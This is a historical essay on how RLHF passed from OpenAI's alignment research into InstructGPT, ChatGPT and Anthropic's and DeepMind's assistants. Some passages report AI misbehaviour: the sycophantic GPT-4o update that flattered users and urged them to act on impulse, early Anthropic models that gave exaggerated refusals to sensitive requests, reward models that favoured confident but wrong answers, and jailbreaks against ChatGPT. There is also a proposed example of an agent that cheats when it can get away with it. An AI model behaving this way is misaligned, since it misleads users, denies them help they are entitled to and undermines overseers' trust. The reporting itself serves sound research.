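They also acknowledged that they had chosen one target among several. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished between aligning a system with someone's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Suppose a student asks for help staying awake for three nights before an exam. A list of stimulants follows the instruction, a study timetable may serve the intention behind it, and advice to sleep probably serves the student's interests. OpenAI's researchers chose the intention,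 as inferred by labelers, "for simplicity".

They expected readers to ask how this differs from improving a product. In a footnote, they noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before releasing them, but do so to get good performance on their own use case, whereas InstructGPT was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The difference is in purpose, since a company that only wanted a better writing assistant could have followed the same three steps and measured success the same way, by asking which answers labelers preferred on customers' prompts.

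The goal of alignment affected some choices, such as the decision to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers also looked for lessons for later systems. They argued that alignment research had until then been rather abstract, confined to theory, small artificial tasks and public data sets, and that using the method in a real product would show them what worked. They acknowledged that they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

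### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI made the same connection in its announcements. In January 2022 it wrote that it had used techniques from its alignment research to make InstructGPT, which had become the default language model for its customers. The same day, Kahn (2022), *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported in Fortune's AI newsletter that the company had announced significant progress on that problem, which he explained as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what people want. OpenAI's title, "Aligning language models to follow instructions", makes a smaller claim. A reader of the newsletter would have had little reason to distinguish between a model that writes better emails and progress on controlling machines far more capable than people.

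In a post of August 2022, OpenAI said that it aimed to make artificial general intelligence "aligned with human values and follow human intent". It planned to train AI using human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate AI, and build a system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. It would try to align the most capable systems available and see what worked. RLHF was the first stage of this plan, and later stages were supposed to deal with its failures.

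Leike had pointed out a weakness of the last stage that March. He wrote that an AI system good at alignment research might be close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general, and that the more general system could arrive first or have a larger effect.

### The argument over the word

Critics in the AI safety community objected that work like InstructGPT was too readily called "alignment". *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is mostly a reply to them. Some said that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. In the comments on that post, Oliver Habryka wrote that he had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling language models. Others said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, while some harmful behaviour looks fine. Critics also argued that if training on human judgements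 can never align a very capable system, calling it a first step misleads people about where the research is going and weakens what should be a shared view that the approach will fail.

Christiano agreed with part of this. He rejected what he called "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wrote that improving the method is not automatically alignment work or good for the world. Researchers should have to argue that a project helps with an important failure. He gave examples of projects that would pass:

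- making models reliable where a single failure would be very costly, or where researchers cannot train on the situations the model will face;
- getting correct answers on questions that the people supervising a model cannot easily judge;
- fixing cases where there is good reason to think that a model knows what people want and does something else;
- deliberately producing small examples of the feared failures, such as an agent that behaves well until it can get away with cheating.

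InstructGPT fits the third reasonably well, because GPT-3 could often do what its users wanted if they found the right prompt, but did not do it by default. It fits the second less well, because labelers could judge most of the answers without help. The book summarizer fits the second much better, although it was a less useful product.

Christiano's main defence was his old argument that the basic method had to come first. He added that much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, or that would matter only if RLHF needed impossibly large amounts of human feedback. He also argued that building RLHF gave alignment researchers practice in turning an idea into a working system. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, lacked that experience and dismissed plans as too complicated when some were hardly more complex than RLHF with AI assistants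 to help the human judges. In Christiano's view, a field that avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful would have trouble putting any of its ideas into practice.

He replied to the charge that RLHF hides problems by arguing that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the raw behaviour. They can also train a model on the judgements of weak supervisors and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a system misleading the people who judge it. If developers left RLHF out to keep the faults visible, he expected them to use other quick fixes or add it later.

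He accepted that if the whole approach could not work, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would be unreal, but he did not think the critics had shown this. Almost all of their arguments apply only to systems beyond human level, he wrote, and nobody knows how far beyond. The dispute over the word "alignment" therefore depends on whether methods that work on today's models can be extended, with AI help, to systems that people cannot judge alone. If they can, InstructGPT was early alignment research that also made a good product, and if they can't, its main lasting effect was the product. OpenAI's 2022 measurements could not settle this, because labelers could still judge most of InstructGPT's answers for themselves.

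## How did the method get into OpenAI's products?

In 2020, OpenAI released an API that let other companies use GPT-3 in their software. Over the next two years it offered API customers a series of models that followed instructions better, and on 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI trained all of these later models on human demonstrations, ratings or comparisons, but it used reinforcement learning on only some of them, and the models' names did not indicate which.

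### Which models used RLHF

Selected customers began testing an early Instruct model in January 2021. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. Its announcement described the three steps of RLHF and presented the new default models as the result. But OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe later.

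The description came in a "model index for researchers", a web page that listed the models on the API and how OpenAI had trained them. CSDN's *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, an article on a Chinese site for programmers, includes a translation of the index, which divides the Instruct models into three groups:

- OpenAI trained davinci-instruct-beta by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.
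- It trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". This was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.
- It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, against a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

Only text-davinci-003 fits the usual definition of RLHF. A June 2023 copy of OpenAI's list of models, *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), agrees with the index. It describes text-davinci-002 as having similar abilities to text-davinci-003 but being trained "with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning".

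FeedME used human judgements to choose which answers to train on, then trained the model to imitate them token by token, as in any supervised fine-tuning. If labelers rated four answers to a prompt 7, 6, 4 and 2, FeedME would train the model to write the first and discard the other three. A reward model could learn from all six pairs of answers, including that the last is worse than the third.

Still, RLHF may have influenced the FeedME models indirectly. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike said the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", but he did not say how OpenAI had trained them. If some had been trained with RLHF, the FeedME models would have learned to imitate their outputs.

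The sequence, as far as OpenAI's documentation and announcements establish it, was this.

| Model | Available | Starting point | Training after next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | GPT-3 | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Probably the version in testing from January 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | The default from January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
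| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |

GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's name for a newer series of models, trained on a mixture of text and computer code. A Microsoft employee quoted the index's description of the series in reply to Machida (2023), *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. The base model was code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were fine-tuned by the same method but started from different base models, so comparing them shows little about the method. Text-davinci-003 was an improvement on text-davinci-002, so comparing those two is a better test of what reinforcement learning added. The test is still imperfect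 because, according to the index, OpenAI might have trained its models on different data.

The index also matches the models in OpenAI's papers with those the company sold. It pairs the InstructGPT paper's 175-billion-parameter supervised model with davinci-instruct-beta, but lists no close match for any of the paper's three RLHF models. So when InstructGPT became the default, customers did not receive the model that labelers had preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time.

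### Did OpenAI mislead its customers?

Many people assumed that the Instruct models on the API had been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's mode collapse, a tendency to give a narrow range of outputs. The model had not been trained with RLHF. The writer had discussed its odd behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake.

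In a later forum discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but agreed that its documentation was easy to misread. This person added that individual researchers had done more than the company to correct the error.

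The accusation of lying is weaker because OpenAI disclosed in the January 2022 footnote that the training was different. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that used no reinforcement learning, especially in an announcement about RLHF. The confusion also affected how people judged RLHF, because for most of 2022 the default models that customers used were trained by supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen examples.

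OpenAI released text-davinci-003 just before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike said the model was largely equivalent, though not identical, to the InstructGPT models. He said it scored higher on human preference ratings than its base model "without being fundamentally more capable", and that the fine-tuning had needed very little computing and data compared with the original training.

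### A second project, built on WebGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT rather than starting as the next version of the Instruct models, according to Schulman's account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024). He said it was clear after the first version of WebGPT that the next should hold a conversation, because people who ask a question usually want to ask another, and the model should sometimes ask what they meant. His team started building an assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. They soon found that it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but the team gave this less attention once they saw how much the model already knew.

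OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort at the time was on instruction following, because it was selling instruction-following models. GPT-4, the next large model, finished training in August 2022, and its first fine-tuned versions used the instruction-following methods. Schulman said they sometimes gave amazing answers but also made things up and could be "pretty unhinged". People at the company forgot about chat for a while, but his team kept working on it and eventually combined the instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both.

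The acknowledgements in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT fit this account of two projects that joined. Schulman comes first, and ten of the InstructGPT paper's twenty authors also appear, including Ouyang, Lowe and Leike.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, "with slight differences in the data collection setup". These differences all came from the move to conversation.

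For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions as they wrote the replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed it with these conversations.

To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the assistant. OpenAI then picked one of the assistant's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. Each ranking therefore covered a reply within a conversation, where a good answer depends on what the user has already said. OpenAI trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

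Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said that it started from the same language model as InstructGPT (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). He must have meant one of the later Instruct models, because the InstructGPT paper used GPT-3. He also said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

Schulman told Patel that chat made the trainers' work easier. Labelers for the Instruct models had to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text in a helpful way, which is a poorly defined task, whereas most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. As a result, the chat model ended up with a more coherent personality. He said it was also better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge than text-davinci-003, which was good at writing and poetry but weaker on facts.

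Some of ChatGPT's habits came from the raters' preferences. Leike told Heaven that nobody had deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters had ranked answers containing it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, added that the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but had also begun to favour what they considered good practice, like not pretending to be a person.

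OpenAI's announcement listed other faults and traced several to the training method. It attributed the model's wordiness to over-optimization and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The 2020 summarization reward model had also given higher scores to longer summaries.

False statements were harder to deal with. The company gave three reasons for this:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
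- Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly.
- Supervised training misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the trainer writes down what the trainer knows.

The last problem can arise when a trainer looks up the date of an obscure battle and includes it in an answer. If the model never learned the date, the example trains it to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned them. If a trainer instead answers "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the example trains it to withhold what it has learned.

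### What the team expected

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". Agarwal told Heaven that the team had not considered it a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use. Staff and outside groups tried to make it misbehave before the release, and trusted users tested it. Schulman worried most that it would make things up. The team's limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models, so they went ahead.

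Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. According to a press account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had passed a million users within five days. Many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had launched. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported estimates of 100 million users in January.

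ChatGPT's popularity puzzled the people who built it too. Schulman had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Fedus thought any general-purpose chatbot was likely to fail because so many had before. Leike noted that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and said of ChatGPT's popularity, "we don't understand". Schulman thought ChatGPT scored about the same as the earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use, because it was better at inferring what people wanted and let them correct it. The free website with a text box must also have helped, but none of these interviews separates its effect from that of the training.

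### How users became a source of training data

Customers had supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT, and paid labelers had judged the answers. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, users could also judge answers. OpenAI asked them to report bad outputs through the website and offered a chance to win up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback.

In the weeks after the release, staff collected some of the worst examples people had found, some of which had spread on Twitter while others were reported to the company privately. Many were jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Agarwal said OpenAI added these to its training and testing data. The researchers also had one chatbot attack another, and used the successful attacks to train ChatGPT to ignore them.

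Schulman told Patel in 2024 that repeating this cycle of releasing a model and collecting new data was one reason GPT-4 had improved since its launch. Patel put the improvement at about 100 Elo points, which means people would prefer the newer version's answer about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of it to training after the next-token stage, including more and better data and changes in what OpenAI asked its labelers to do.

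OpenAI kept a version, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for customers who did not want a chatbot. OpenAI's notice, which the blogger Durner reproduced, described the model as a replacement for text-davinci-003, trained in a similar way.

### From one reward to several

By 2025, human preference was one of several signals OpenAI used to train the models in its products. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI started from a base model and fine-tuned it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

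InstructGPT had the same basic stages, but apart from the KL penalty, its reward came from a single reward model. With several rewards, developers have to decide how much each should count. OpenAI called choosing the right set a difficult question and said that each signal "has its quirks".

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

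The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how changing the weights alone can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.50. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

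In over-optimization, a reward model gives high scores to answers that people do not like, but many GPT-4o users may have liked the sycophantic answers when they rated them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had warned in 2018 about training a system on users' satisfaction.

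The tests before the release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on users' approval, which had also helped to train the model. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

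It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without that reward, which would have tested its effect directly.

OpenAI kept using user feedback. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when users' ratings looked good.

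## How did the method reach Anthropic?

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic, which published a paper on its own chat assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT preprint.

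### Who left and who stayed

Most of Anthropic's first employees left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The article lists Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Amanda Askell, Catherine Olsson, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Kamal Ndousse, Benjamin Mann and Nicholas Joseph. A LessWrong thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, adds Daniela Amodei and Chris Olah. Olah had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei.

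Three of these people had worked on OpenAI's human feedback papers. Dario Amodei co-wrote four of them, from 2017 to 2020, and Brown co-wrote two. Askell is one of InstructGPT's twenty authors, although that paper appeared about a year after she left OpenAI. More of the group had worked on GPT-3. Brown led its engineering, and McCandlish, Henighan, Mann, Clark and Askell all co-wrote the paper.

Most of the human feedback team did not go to Anthropic. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe stayed at OpenAI and worked on InstructGPT. Nisan Stiennon, first author of the 2020 paper, and Daniel Ziegler, first author of the 2019 paper, co-wrote OpenAI's book summarization paper of September 2021, though this does not show how long they stayed. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time as Anthropic's founders but did not join them. Leike had just arrived to replace him.

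### What moved and what Anthropic rebuilt

Anthropic's founders brought a research programme with them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues shared some researchers' concern that aligning extremely capable AI would be a qualitatively different problem from aligning current systems. But they thought the best way to study the problem was to align current models first and then test how well the methods scaled. Christiano gave a similar reason for building basic RLHF before anything more ambitious.

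The researchers also stayed in touch with their former colleagues. Askell and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions, and Leike and Wu for comments on a draft. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) thanks all three for feedback, along with Jacob Hilton of the WebGPT project.

Anthropic built its own language models and software and collected its own feedback data. It trained seven models, with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens of text and Python code. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the reinforcement learning software and wrote the PPO implementation, and Amodei and Brown helped lead the engineering. According to AI Business, Jones was the only publicly listed employee who had not worked at OpenAI. Mann led the work on the website for collecting human feedback.

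Some of what Anthropic used from OpenAI was public. OpenAI had published PPO in 2017, and Bai and colleagues followed the training recipe from the 2020 summarization paper. Askell and colleagues also used the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released with that paper. They did not report how much they relied on unpublished experience, such as which training settings had failed at OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much time the founders' background saved.

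### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for missing information. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty, so it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. The researchers acknowledged that the three criteria can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with something harmful.

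Before trying RLHF, Anthropic's researchers tested how well a prompt alone could make a language model act as a good assistant. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these before each real conversation, and the model continued in the same style. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the largest models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but tended to produce less with it.

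A long prompt leaves less room for the conversation, so the researchers developed context distillation. They recorded the model's next-token predictions with the prompt, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would have a different effect. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list will only learn that such lists are common. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost a little quality.

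The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions, but it made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better at it. This was early evidence that the "alignment tax" might shrink as models grew.

Contractors rated the 52-billion-parameter model about the same as the 13-billion-parameter one. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable. They suspected that the contractors, who had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, could not see the difference. This mattered for RLHF because it can only teach a model distinctions that the people judging its answers notice.

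### When is a reward model better than imitation?

OpenAI had found that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on summaries. Askell and colleagues wanted to know when to expect this, so they compared reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models, with models trained only to imitate the better of two texts. They measured how often each kind of model picked the better text in a pair. The imitation model's choice was the text to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

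On three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, reward models did much better than imitation models, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two differed little. For one of these tasks, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests, had models write eight versions of each, and trained on which versions passed. The imitation model ranked new code about as well as the reward model did.

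Askell and colleagues attributed the difference to the examples available for imitation. When quality varies continuously, imitation must either use only the best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. Code that passes its tests provides plenty of good examples to imitate. They also acknowledged that their code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation a strong competitor. Another group, with only thousands of maths problems, had found that training a model to check solutions benefited more from additional data than imitation did.

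They also reduced the amount of human feedback a reward model needs. Before training on human comparisons, the model learned from millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, such as a popular answer and a less popular one. This helped the largest models most when they had few comparisons to learn from. Labelling each text good or bad worked better than teaching the model which text ranked higher. On average this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs of the final data. The researchers suggested that a model taught a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the new task ranks texts differently.

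The December 2021 paper did not use reinforcement learning. The researchers saw their tests partly as a forecast of how well it would work, since a policy is unlikely to learn behaviour that its reward model cannot recognize.

### Two kinds of human judgement

For the 2022 assistant, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

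Bai and colleagues gave workers less guidance than OpenAI did, letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without testing whether the workers' choices agreed with the researchers'. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest came mostly from Upwork. Workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in a test for OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Bai and colleagues hoped that more varied data would make up for the lower agreement.

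The comparisons came in three batches. The second used best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, usually with n = 16.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Trained with RLHF, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

### The conflict between helpful and harmless

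A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting the red-teaming choices, and a model trained only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance on helpfulness. This may be because the two kinds of data favor opposite behavior. The first model will tend to prefer the reply with the better plan when a user asks for help robbing a bank, while the second may prefer a cautious, unhelpful reply when a user asks for help with an essay.

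Training reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data worked, and it worked better with larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to balance in the policies. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They scored near the top of the range in the human data for harmlessness but could still improve on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because refusing is easy to learn, since "I can't answer that" is a safe reply to almost any harmful request, while a helpful answer takes skill.

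Their way of collecting data made the problem worse because workers always continued with the more harmful reply, which left few examples of a good response to someone with bad intentions. The researchers wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply instead.

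### Updating the model every week

The first batches contained few comparisons of very good replies. To get more, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers chat with it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks.

This weekly cycle was closer to the large batches of OpenAI's 2020 summarization project than to its online training of GPT-2 in 2019. Because RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, the researchers gave workers several versions of the model at once.

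Crowdworkers clearly preferred the updated models, but those models had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Workers preferred the second policy, so the quality of the data mattered as well as the quantity. The improvement was smaller than the reward models predicted, which suggests some over-optimization.

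Bai and colleagues also looked for over-optimization without collecting new judgements. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The researchers noted that this test misses errors both models share.

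### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

During much of training, the reward rose in a straight line when the researchers plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Their explanation uses a small change to the policy, which can be written as δ. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and positive for any change in either direction, so it begins to grow with the square of δ. The starting model has not trained for this reward, so a small change in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to δ:

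KL ≈ cδ² and reward gain ≈ bδ, so reward gain ≈ (b/√c) × √KL

Here b and c are constants. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. If a policy gains 1 point at a divergence of 4, it should gain 2 points at 16 and 3 points at 36.

The linear relation lets researchers estimate how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. Bai and colleagues speculated that it holds while training only makes the model choose better among things it could already write, and fails when training teaches new skills.

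The straight line describes the score that the policy trains on, which may differ from people's judgments. Gao and colleagues plotted a "gold" score against the same square root, and it did not follow a straight line.

### Did the training make the model less capable?

The benchmark results looked better than OpenAI's. RLHF lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models but, when the prompt contained no worked examples, raised those of its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues concluded that large models get an "alignment bonus", and warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion.

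This is consistent with InstructGPT's declines on SQuAD, DROP and translation, because Anthropic's main benchmarks did not include those tests. Both groups used HellaSwag, where PPO alone lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model, while Anthropic's training raised the scores of its large models. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic listed the possible answers in the prompt for its multiple-choice tests, a format that tended to help large models.

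The gain on code was also modest. RLHF improved the large model's Python even though the training conversations contained hardly any code, but using a good prompt with the model without RLHF worked slightly better.

### How Anthropic's method differed from InstructGPT's

The two assistants used the same basic method, but several choices differed.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |
|---|---|---|
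| Before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by labelers | Context distillation of a prompt |
| Largest policy | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Reward model for the largest policy | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Human feedback | Rankings of four to nine answers to a prompt | Choices between two replies in a conversation |
| Harmful requests | Labelers put helpfulness first | Separate red-teaming data |
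| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary text mixed into PPO | Yes | No |

Bai and colleagues considered harmlessness training the main difference between their work and OpenAI's. Anthropic also used almost no KL penalty. At a divergence of 100, which its policies seldom reached, the penalty would have lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

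As an extra test, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' about 56% of the time. The researchers advised caution because many of the writers' questions were easy and unlike real requests.

Bai and colleagues also found a limit of human feedback that better training would not remove. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. In one test the researchers wrote, the reward model scored a confident but partly wrong explanation of American elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. People stop penalizing mistakes once they become subtle enough, so Bai and colleagues did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

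### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a language model's. They began with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful. It answered harmful requests, criticized each answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of replies to harmful requests, and another language model chose the better of each pair according to one of 16 principles, such as preferring the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers fitted a reward model to the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the policy as in ordinary RLHF.

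At the same level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also almost never gave evasive answers. Part of the improvement may have come from a change in criteria, since the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Too much training still caused over-optimization, and some versions told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts.

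People still chose the principles, supplied every helpfulness label and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. But the researchers could now change what counted as harmless by rewriting the principles instead of collecting a new set of labels.

### Leike and Schulman join Anthropic

Two more leaders of OpenAI's work went to Anthropic in 2024. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May, within hours of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). John Schulman, who had led WebGPT and ChatGPT, left in August. His departure left OpenAI with three of its 11 founders (Fortune, 2024).

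With Amodei and Schulman on its staff, Anthropic employed an author of each of OpenAI's five main human feedback papers. This ended when Schulman left for the AI start-up Thinking Machines, according to the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. In his farewell note he thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario and others" at Anthropic, so Jan Leike was evidently working there by then.

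## How did DeepMind come to train dialogue agents this way?

DeepMind researchers worked on RLHF from the start. Three of them were Christiano's co-authors in 2017, and most of the group that added demonstrations to the method in 2018 worked at DeepMind too. But those experiments used games and simulated robots. DeepMind published its main language systems trained on human preferences in 2022, after Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI. The first, GopherCite, answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. The second, Sparrow, holds a conversation, searches the web when that helps, and has a list of rules to follow.

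### What Irving brought with him

Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He spent two years there, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), which would put his departure in the second half of 2019, around the time of the September paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences. That paper still listed him at OpenAI. He went on to lead DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI at the start of 2021.

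In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving said that at OpenAI he, Christiano and Amodei had studied safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models until they needed to try them in real language. He said he had "carried that forward at DeepMind doing similar work".

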